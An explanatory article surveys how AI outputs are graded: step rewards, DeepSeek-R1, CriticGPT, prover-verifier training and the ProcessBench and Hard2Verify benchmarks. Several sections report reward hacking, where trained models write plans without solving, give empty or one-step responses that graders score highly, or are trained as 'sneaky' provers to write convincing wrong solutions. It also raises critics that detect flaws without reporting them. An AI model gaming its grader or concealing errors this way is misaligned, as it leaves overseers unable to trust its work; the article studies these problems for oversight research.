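### Why DeepSeek went back to grading answers

DeepSeek's researchers helped create Math-Shepherd, but the company left step rewards out of its best-known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with the key and ran code against tests, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

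DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, since labels from models may be unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. DeepSeek also says that using a PRM to supply the reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its scores by exploiting the grader's flaws. Retraining the PRM to keep up would use more computing power and complicate the process.

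R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but the evidence that PRMs must fail is much weaker. DeepSeek gives no figures for its PRM experiments. Its published example of reward hacking involves a helpfulness grader, whose scores rose while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek also says that its failures don't prove the approach can't work, and that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers.

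Math-Shepherd's successful training runs seem to contradict DeepSeek, but scale may explain part of the difference. Wang, Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, while R1-Zero is roughly a hundred times larger and was trained for 10,400 steps. A larger model trained for that long has far more opportunity to find a grader's weaknesses.

Outcome rewards are also limited to tasks whose answers a program can check. For general requests, DeepSeek used learned graders, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

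### How a model learns to please the grader

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied how this happens. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores as rewards. When they summed the rewards in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately, even though the PRM had learned from human labels. The model being trained learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it.

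Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own reward plus those of all later steps. Suppose a solution has two harmless planning lines, which the PRM scores at +0.8 each, and then a wrong calculation at −0.6. (These scores are invented.)

| Step | PRM score | Credit when scores are added | Credit from the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| More planning | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
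| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Adding the scores makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, even though the PRM graded every line sensibly. Cheng and colleagues instead gave each step up to the worst one the lowest score in the solution and gave later steps nothing, which made the whole failed attempt less likely. With this change, training on PRM scores matched training on answer-key rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

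Their models also learned other ways to hack the reward, such as putting a whole response into one step or writing no steps at all. Adding 10% answer-key rewards to the PRM's scores gave the best results and reduced the hacking further. But answer checking had risks too, because long, repetitive responses that the checking program had marked correct could ruin a model within five updates.

Reward hacking is still a problem in recent work. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained on a conventional PRM's scores learned to produce empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM rated highly. A PRM trained without labels delayed the hacking substantially but didn't prevent it. In another run, the model wrote its full solution as a single long step.

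### Step rewards from final answers

DeepSeek's objections have not ended work on step rewards. One line of research avoids both step labels and rollouts by extracting step scores from a grader that has learned only from final answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) calls such a grader an implicit PRM. It is a language model trained alongside a fixed reference copy, and its score for a step is

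step reward = β × log(P ÷ P₀)

P is the probability that the trained model gives to the step's text, P₀ is the probability that the reference copy gives it, and β sets the scale. When β is 1, the reward is log 2, or about +0.69, if training has doubled the step's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, and about −0.69 if training has halved it.

Training applies the same formula to whole solutions and teaches the grader to score right answers high and wrong ones low. Because a solution's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, taking the logarithm splits the solution's total score into one part for each step. Adding actual step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

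Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used this for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME, which keeps updating the grader on the model's latest attempts, using the answer key to judge them. This fairly directly addresses DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, because new labels take almost no extra work. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they improved average results on several reasoning tests by 15.1% over the version trained only to imitate solutions. That figure covers the whole procedure, so it doesn't isolate the value of the step rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to the actions of AI agents.

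An implicit PRM still measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, so it shares the basic weakness of rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues tested two that Cui's team released, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, roughly the same as Math-Shepherd's PRM. They also reported errors in more than half of the GSM8K solutions that had none. They may help train a model, but they are poor at showing a person where an argument goes wrong.

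### Step labels from worked solutions

Many training problems come with a full worked solution, which rollouts ignore. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026) have a language model match each step of a new solution to the relevant parts of the worked one, explain whether the step is right, and label it, all in one pass. A step can correspond to several lines of the worked solution, or to none. Comparing steps with a worked solution risks the bias toward one route that OpenAI had tried to avoid in its labellers. The instructions and examples in *SPARE* are meant to limit this bias by allowing for different routes.

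The method processed fewer than half as many tokens as labelling by tree search. The gains in selecting solutions were small. With 256 solutions per problem, a PRM trained on these labels and combined with voting solved 32.4% of the MATH test problems, compared with 31.2% for an answer-trained grader combined with voting. The method also worked on questions about text and spatial relations. Its labels contained different kinds of errors from those of tree search, so Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which resembles the Qwen team's filter. The method needs more from people than an answer key, because its labels depend on the quality of the worked solutions.

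### Combining steps and outcomes in 2026

Much of the 2026 work keeps the answer check and adds step grading. *VeriGate* describes the problem as how to use step scores without losing the reliability of outcome rewards. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to Cui's method of the same name, offers a simple solution. A model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and a grader judges its reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise. The grader can withhold a reward but can't grant one for a wrong answer, so an empty response earns nothing. A model could still learn to make bad reasoning look sound when its answer is right.

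*SPRM* (2026) also revives agreement filtering in a new form. It estimates in two ways whether a step helped or hurt a solution, and trains on the step's label only if the two estimates agree.

Researchers still disagree about how to audit a step grader. Zhang and colleagues want to test graders on reasoning in which people have marked the errors, while *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues for judging a grader by the models it trains. The two methods may often give the same result, since the *PRIME* benchmark reports that graders' scores on it strongly predict how well the models trained with them perform. But if a grader is meant to help a person find mistakes, the quality of the models it trains is only indirect evidence that it can.

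## CriticGPT: a model points out errors and a person decides

A PRM's score can show a person which line to distrust, but not why. A critic is a grader that describes errors in words, so a person can check each criticism and reject the bad ones. In 2024, OpenAI's best-known critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code written by ChatGPT. It built on an earlier OpenAI project on summaries.

### Finding flaws in summaries

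In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The models learned by imitating criticisms that people had written. In one example, a summary says only that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, but the story's last words reveal that its king is a character in the video game Minecraft. The criticism is that the summary should mention the video game.

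The team then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from the best model, which they could adopt with one click and then edit. Labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted. They also judged model-written summaries more harshly, finding something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for labellers working alone, and giving an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

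A longer list could mean that labellers were accepting bad criticisms. Saunders and colleagues checked for this with summaries that people had written to be misleading. The writer of each summary described the flaw they had hidden, then judged whether other labellers had found it and whether those labellers' criticisms were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
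| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid criticisms barely changed, so the extra flaws were mostly real. But because labellers wrote more criticisms, the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

People still found the model's criticisms substantially less helpful than human ones, so a critic can be useful to a person without being better than one. Saunders and colleagues were more worried that a model might detect a flaw and not mention it. They compared models' ability to recognize flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was closing as models got larger.

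### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the human ratings used to train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss bugs, training rewards code that only looks right.

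*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. One question asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass the check. It also warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location.

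Both warnings are right, but the replacement CriticGPT suggested would block the similarly named folder but not the links. CriticGPT also overstated other issues in the same code, such as the function opening files only for reading. A person needs to know some Python to judge these comments.

The same difficulty affects training. Contractors who rate critiques of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct, or whether every critique missed something serious. The team therefore had them plant bugs:

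1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug, and describes it as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor compares four critiques without being told their source. Models wrote three, and the fourth comes from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the planted bug, missed other serious problems or reported fake ones, and on its overall quality.
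4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that score well.

Contractors tended to overrate critiques based on their own descriptions, so in the final tests nobody rated a critique they had written. They agreed with one another much more often about whether a critique had found the planted bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs scored much worse, though GPT-4 did the scoring in that comparison instead of human raters.

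Planted errors are still a common way to test graders. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests model reviewers of research papers by, for example, changing a "2.25× speed-up" in the abstract to 2.5× and leaving the correct figure in the results. However, the mistakes people plant differ from the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

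### Completeness against hallucinated errors

Like other graders, a critic can catch more errors by flagging more problems, but it then also produces more nitpicks and more hallucinated errors (errors that don't exist). McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

The program makes the critic start by quoting some part of the code, and samples four versions of the comment that follows. It keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another quotation to each, and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques of different lengths. The program returns the one with the highest value of

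reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose the search has produced a short critique and a long one (the scores are invented):

| Critique | Quoted passages | Reward model's score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Long | 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The reward model gives the short critique a higher score, perhaps because some of the long one's comments are doubtful. With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique is still chosen, but a modifier of 0.3 gives the extra comments enough weight that the long one is chosen instead. OpenAI could therefore adjust how thorough the critic was without retraining it. The usual setting gave about four comments per critique.

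McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for the people who use the critiques. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each, which was too expensive.

### How the critiques compared with people's

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up.

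On planted bugs, CriticGPT found substantially more than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind, though. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons. (OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives a figure of 63%, but for a comparison with critiques by ordinary ChatGPT.)

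The natural errors were easier to find than the planted ones. A person had also already found every one of them, so this test can't show whether CriticGPT catches natural errors that people miss. The contractors weren't the best possible reviewers either, and McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models. They attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

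Another experiment looked for errors that people had missed. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second person who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

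The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate check that didn't select answers this way. The difference therefore doesn't show that critiques make people four times as good at finding problems. If CriticGPT flagged half of the "flawless" answers, for instance, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of all "flawless" answers. A wrong critique may also have persuaded some of the contractors. The experiment still shows that a critic can pick out answers that deserve another look, and that a "flawless" rating from one person isn't very reliable.

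### What the person adds

To test people and CriticGPT together, the team gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

| Reviewer | Completeness | Hallucinated errors and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
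| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People working with CriticGPT mainly removed some of its false complaints and found few extra bugs. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of an unassisted person in 60.4% of comparisons. The figure for CriticGPT alone was slightly higher, at 62.8%, although the margins of error overlap. So there is no sign that adding a person made raters like the critiques more.

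Filtering by a person still helped, because at a given level of completeness the joint critiques contained fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques did at any search setting. Whether this justifies paying for a person's time depends on how much harm a false complaint does and whether a model could do the filtering instead. DeepSeek later trained a model to do it.

The contractors didn't remove every false complaint, and the reviews they wrote with CriticGPT contained more of them than reviews written without help. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated error. So a critic can cause errors as well as prevent them, even when a person makes the final decision.

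### Better reviews, but not clearly better decisions

Most of these results are people's opinions of critiques, but in one experiment McAleese and colleagues could check people's decisions against test results. They gave contractors two solutions to each of several difficult competition programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly.

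McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. A stronger critic might well have helped, but the result was negative in their most direct test of whether critiques lead people to the right answer.

The researchers also never tested whether CriticGPT helps train better models, which was the project's final purpose. That would have meant training one version of ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ratings made without it, then comparing their code. Finding more bugs should improve the ratings, but a critic can also introduce its own biases, which the trained model may then pick up.

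The code CriticGPT reviewed was also short, and the model could not look through a project's other files. It looked for errors that a comment can point to in one place, but a real bug may come from the way distant parts of a program interact.

Saunders and colleagues had asked whether models detect flaws that they don't mention, and that question also remained open. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to classify whether someone had tampered with code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore a poor measure of everything a model can detect, so comparing it with written critiques won't show how much a critic leaves out.

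### From experiment to everyday code review

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI now uses a quite different reviewer, which is part of Codex, its coding agent. This reviewer can read the whole project and run code, and it checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

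Trębacz and colleagues accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right and, if right, saves an hour of later repairs. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Its value is 0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. A comment about a typo that saves one minute and takes two to check is worth −1 minute, even if it is certainly right.

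A grader used in training needs different settings from one that points out errors to a person. Trębacz and colleagues want it to catch as many errors as possible, and false alarms matter less because no person has to read them. They therefore treat the two as separate graders.

Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, with a rate of 53% for code written by people and 46% for changes written entirely by Codex. This suggests that people find the comments worth acting on, but it is only a rough measure of accuracy, since a programmer may follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described dismissing comments and then discovering, after an hour of close study, that they were right. Even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

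That weakens the assumption that a person can easily check a critic's work. Trębacz also said that people were starting to treat the reviewer's approval as evidence that code is safe. Using the same underlying model to write and review code adds another risk, because the model could learn to write flawed code that its own reviews don't catch. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it watches for a drop in useful comments on Codex's code.

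### Other studies of people working with critics

Model critics and people often notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's reviews of 240 proposed code changes with 739 comments from human reviewers. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but found 10% of the problems that people had raised. The study tested an old model and judged it against human comments, so it is weak evidence of how good today's critics are. But it shows why a critic may not save time if people still have to do their own review and then check the critic's comments.

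In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviews for checking the papers' code, and one thought this was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than the human ones.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met legal requirements. An assistant that cited passages from the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24% to 34%. They made fewer false objections, and there was no evidence that they missed more real problems. A cited passage is probably much quicker to check than a claim about how a program behaves.

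The timing of the help may also matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools with developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One showed a machine-written review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers mostly preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The study measured their preferences, but seeing a review first could still steer developers away from problems it doesn't mention.

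Some researchers hope people could supervise very capable models by judging criticisms of criticisms. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, argue that each added layer of criticism makes the judgment easier, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's evaluation without repeating all the work. They tested this with 32 people with bachelor's degrees, using 64 hard questions from Chinese school mathematics exams. The model they used, Qwen2.5-72B, got about 63% right by itself.

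| What people saw with each question | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 43.75% |
| Two answers from the model | 68.75% |
| The answers and two critiques of them | 70.31% |
| All of that and two critiques of the critiques | 65.62% |

Nearly all the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques led to one more correct answer out of 64, and adding another layer of critiques led to three fewer. On an English test with a smaller model, critiques raised accuracy from 59.38% to 67.19%, or five questions, but another layer lowered it here too. These results offer some support for showing people critiques, but very little for adding more layers of them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI help significantly raised people's accuracy only on questions the AI had answered correctly, which is a problem if the goal is to catch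 the AI's mistakes.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reverses the roles. People write critiques, which a model uses to correct its own descriptions of videos. The people have to find every error and explain how to fix it.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of helping the reader check them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school word problems from GSM8K, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call ease of checking "legibility".

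OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a large model trained only to get the right answer. As its accuracy rose, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on ones from a less heavily trained model.

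To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the large model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier, which had used about a thousand times less computing power in its initial training. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. The reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for that problem. With invented scores, it works like this:

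| Prover's role | Solution | Verifier's score, compared with average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.8 above | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Incorrect | 0.8 above | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Incorrect | 0.8 above | +0.8 |
| Sneaky | Correct | 0.8 above | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Below | −1 |

The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer for the father's age is 45. An early sneaky solution has Shawna's age right, at 9, but gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. All its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to compare it with the question to find the error.

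In the main human test, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately after its training as before, and the trained prover solved more problems. Its improvement was only about half of what training for correct answers alone had achieved, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They also report that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, and may have become tired or learned from experience. The team calls the pilot potentially flawed.

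A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Better settings might have fixed either problem. If the result holds, though, developers can't expect the strongest available verifier to produce the most readable solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues' method needs an answer key, and they tried it on only one set of fairly easy problems. Its sneaky prover could also supply subtle errors for training critics, replacing the bugs that contractors plant by hand. McAleese and colleagues likewise suggested training models to insert bugs, which should look more like models' real mistakes than hand-planted ones do.

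Legibility training may also have lowered accuracy because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a solution that people can check. They add that pressure on the reasoning itself might teach a model to hide its intentions. With a separate explanation, people could check whether the solution is correct, but they would not read the reasoning that produced it.

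## ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and proof grading: how often model graders agree with experts

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured whether people preferred a critique, not whether it was right. A more direct test is to have experts mark model-written mathematics and count how often a model grader reaches the same verdict. Researchers have done this for single steps and for whole proofs. Some report near-expert agreement, others graders that miss almost every error. Much of the difference comes from how hard the work is, what information the grader is given and how the researchers measure agreement.

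### Finding the first wrong step

In December 2024, the Qwen team released *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the error-finding test it later used to compare PRMs. The task is to find only the first wrong step, if there is one, in each of 3,400 solutions, so nobody has to judge the lines that depend on it. OpenAI took the same approach with PRM800K.

One problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model solved it like this:

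1. The cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. So n = 28.

The first error is in step 3, where the rule is false because θ = 0° would give 1 = −1. The right answer is 152. A grader gets credit only for naming step 3, so blaming step 5 or rejecting the solution because 28 is wrong does not count.

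ProcessBench takes its problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer.

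ProcessBench discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. It therefore leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to judge, and graders would probably agree less often with a single expert on unfiltered solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%.

The labels also confirm that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Among solutions from open 2024 models that reached the correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

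### Why approving everything fails

A grader that does little checking can still score well on plain accuracy, so researchers combine two rates, the share of sound items accepted (a) and the share of flawed items caught (c). In ProcessBench, catching a flawed solution means correctly identifying the step where it goes wrong.

balanced accuracy = (a + c) ÷ 2

balanced F1 = 2ac ÷ (a + c)

Suppose a test contains 60 sound solutions and 40 flawed ones:

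| Grader | Sound accepted | Flawed caught | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Misses most errors | 57 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 67% | 60% | 40% |
| Equally good at both | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A grader that approves everything gets 60% plain accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy and a balanced F1 of zero. Balanced F1 is zero because a high value of one rate can't make up for a very low value of the other. Zheng and colleagues call this measure F1, but the longer name avoids confusion with the usual F1, which combines precision and recall.

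ProcessBench reports both kinds of failure. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every sound solution but found only 7.7% of the errors, for a score of 14.3. Llama-3.1-8B found 44.4% of the errors but accepted only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for a score of 10.9.

The main comparison was between PRMs and general language models that had no training as graders. The team just instructed the general models to review each solution and name the first error. The table shows balanced F1 for some of them:

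| Grader | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 82.9 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General, reasoning | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
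| o1-mini | General, reasoning | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The larger general models beat most of the PRMs, but small general models often did worse. The PRMs available at the time also lost more of their accuracy on harder problems, except for the one trained on human labels. This fits the earlier evidence that rollout labels can teach a PRM to approve wrong steps. The PRMs were also much smaller than the best general models, so the comparison doesn't show that training a grader is a bad idea. The Qwen team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM later scored 78.3.

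### Reasoning before the verdict

The two best graders in the table are reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. A grader that works this way is called a generative verifier.

In the cosine example, a generative verifier could test the rule in step 3 by writing that cos 0° is 1 and cos 180° is −1. The model then reads that result when it gives its verdict. A PRM has to recognise the false rule without any written working. Writing also lets the grader use more computation on a difficult step than on an easy one.

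*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) tested how much this helps. The researchers gave a model the problem and the solution up to one step, and had it write its reasoning and then "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect. This still yields a numerical score, because a language model assigns a raw value, called a logit, to each token it might write next:

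score = e^(logit of "1") ÷ (e^(logit of "0") + e^(logit of "1"))

If the logits are 2 for "1" and 0 for "0", the score is about 0.88. The researchers did not train any of the models for grading. They compared checking each step separately with checking the whole solution at once, and also tried taking a majority vote over repeated checks. The table shows balanced F1 on ProcessBench:

| Method | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
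|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, one check | 50.9 | 75.5 |
| Whole solution, majority vote | 71.5 | 77.8 |
| Each step separately, one check | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Each step separately, majority vote | 82.4 | 82.8 |

With voting, both models beat the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 78.3. Solutions in ProcessBench average 7.56 steps, so checking every step once takes about as much compute as checking the whole solution eight times. Checking steps separately performed somewhat better for the compute used, particularly with QwQ. But a PRM still needs far less compute, because it processes the solution only once and generates no text.

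Using more computation to judge a few solutions can still work better than generating many more and judging them quickly. With the same total computation, having the reasoning graders pick the best of 8 solutions gave results 4.3% to 6.6% better than having conventional graders pick the best of 64.

### Hard2Verify: frontier models' mistakes

By late 2025, ProcessBench had two weaknesses as a test of graders. Fairly weak models had written its solutions, and only about 10% of its problems were open-ended, with no short final answer to check. On the rest, a grader that knows or can work out the right answer gets a strong hint about whether a solution contains an error. PRMBench, another test from 2025, has the same limitation as CriticGPT's planted bugs, because a language model inserted its mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K.

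*Hard2Verify*, which researchers at Salesforce released in October 2025, uses natural mistakes by much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, which is for North American undergraduates. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained, and 78.5% of the solutions were for open-ended problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours on the labels, with three rounds of review after the first marking.

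The marking was strict: a step counted as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, even when it followed logically, or if it used a result without enough justification. By this standard, 1,080 steps were correct and 780 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors.

The researchers tested 29 graders on several tasks. The table shows how seven of them did at labelling every step and at finding the first error:

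| Grader | Every step, balanced accuracy | Every step, balanced F1 | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 was clearly the best grader. Its balanced accuracy was 89.7 when the task was only to match the experts on whether a solution contained any error. It was worse at locating the first error, which matters if a person will use its verdict to decide what to read.

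The weaker graders mostly failed by accepting wrong steps as correct. Llama-3.3-70B's scores for labelling every step imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Its balanced F1 for finding the first error had been 58.0 on ProcessBench.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3 on the same task, but the problems were also harder, the mistakes were subtler, most problems had no final answer, and unsupported claims now counted as errors. The last two changes may especially hurt a PRM's score if its training labels depended partly on whether a step led to a known answer, as this one's did. *Hard2Verify* describes the score as worse than random guessing, but it assumes a random grader that grades about half of the flawed solutions correctly. With about nine steps in each solution, randomly guessing the first wrong step would succeed much less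 often.

In one example of a subtle error that was missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal in general but had proved it for only one value. The experts marked the step wrong, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

More reasoning also helped on these problems. gpt-oss-120B had a balanced F1 of 74.6 for labelling steps at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 61.5 at its lowest. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it probably can't do much when the model misses the same gap in every quick check.

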